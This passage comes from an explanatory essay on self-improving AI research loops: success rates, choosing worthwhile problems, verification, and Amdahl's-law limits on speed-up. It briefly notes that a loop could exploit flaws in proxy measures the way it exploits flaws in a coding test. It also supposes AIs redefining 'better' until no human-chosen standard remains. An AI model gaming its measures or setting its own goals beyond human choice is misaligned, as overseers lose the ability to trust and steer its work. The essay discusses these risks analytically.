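Ordinary code can do this sum and move the budget elsewhere. It is harder to know how often a sound method would succeed. If the rate were one trial in fifty rather than one in five, the same ten failures would leave the probability that the method is sound at about 45 percent. An AI does not learn that rate by caring about the result. Experience with similar research helps more, and a loop can store that experience in a file.

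Choosing worthwhile problems is much harder to hand over. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes how self-improving agents stall once they have learned everything a fixed test can distinguish, and proposes a method intended to keep them improving. In Der Spiegel, Yang says that open-ended work may stop after the first loop if the AI does not know whether what it has developed is any good, so he considers verification the real gap. An outside process could produce harder tests automatically, but they are useful only if they measure something that matters.

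Customers supply some of this judgement when they pay for one system over another, and a forecasting model could supply more by predicting which abilities people will want. Both are proxies, and a loop could exploit their flaws as it exploits flaws in a coding test. Zittrain suggests that each new AI might also refine the definition of "better". The loop would then no longer have to wait for people, but after a few generations the systems might be improving by a standard nobody had chosen.

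Companies can avoid that risk by having people choose the problems, though this slows research somewhat. If choosing problems takes 5 percent of current research time and AI speeds up everything else without limit, research could become up to twenty times as fast, by Amdahl's law. So even with an indifferent writer, research could speed up a great deal before human judgement became the main constraint.
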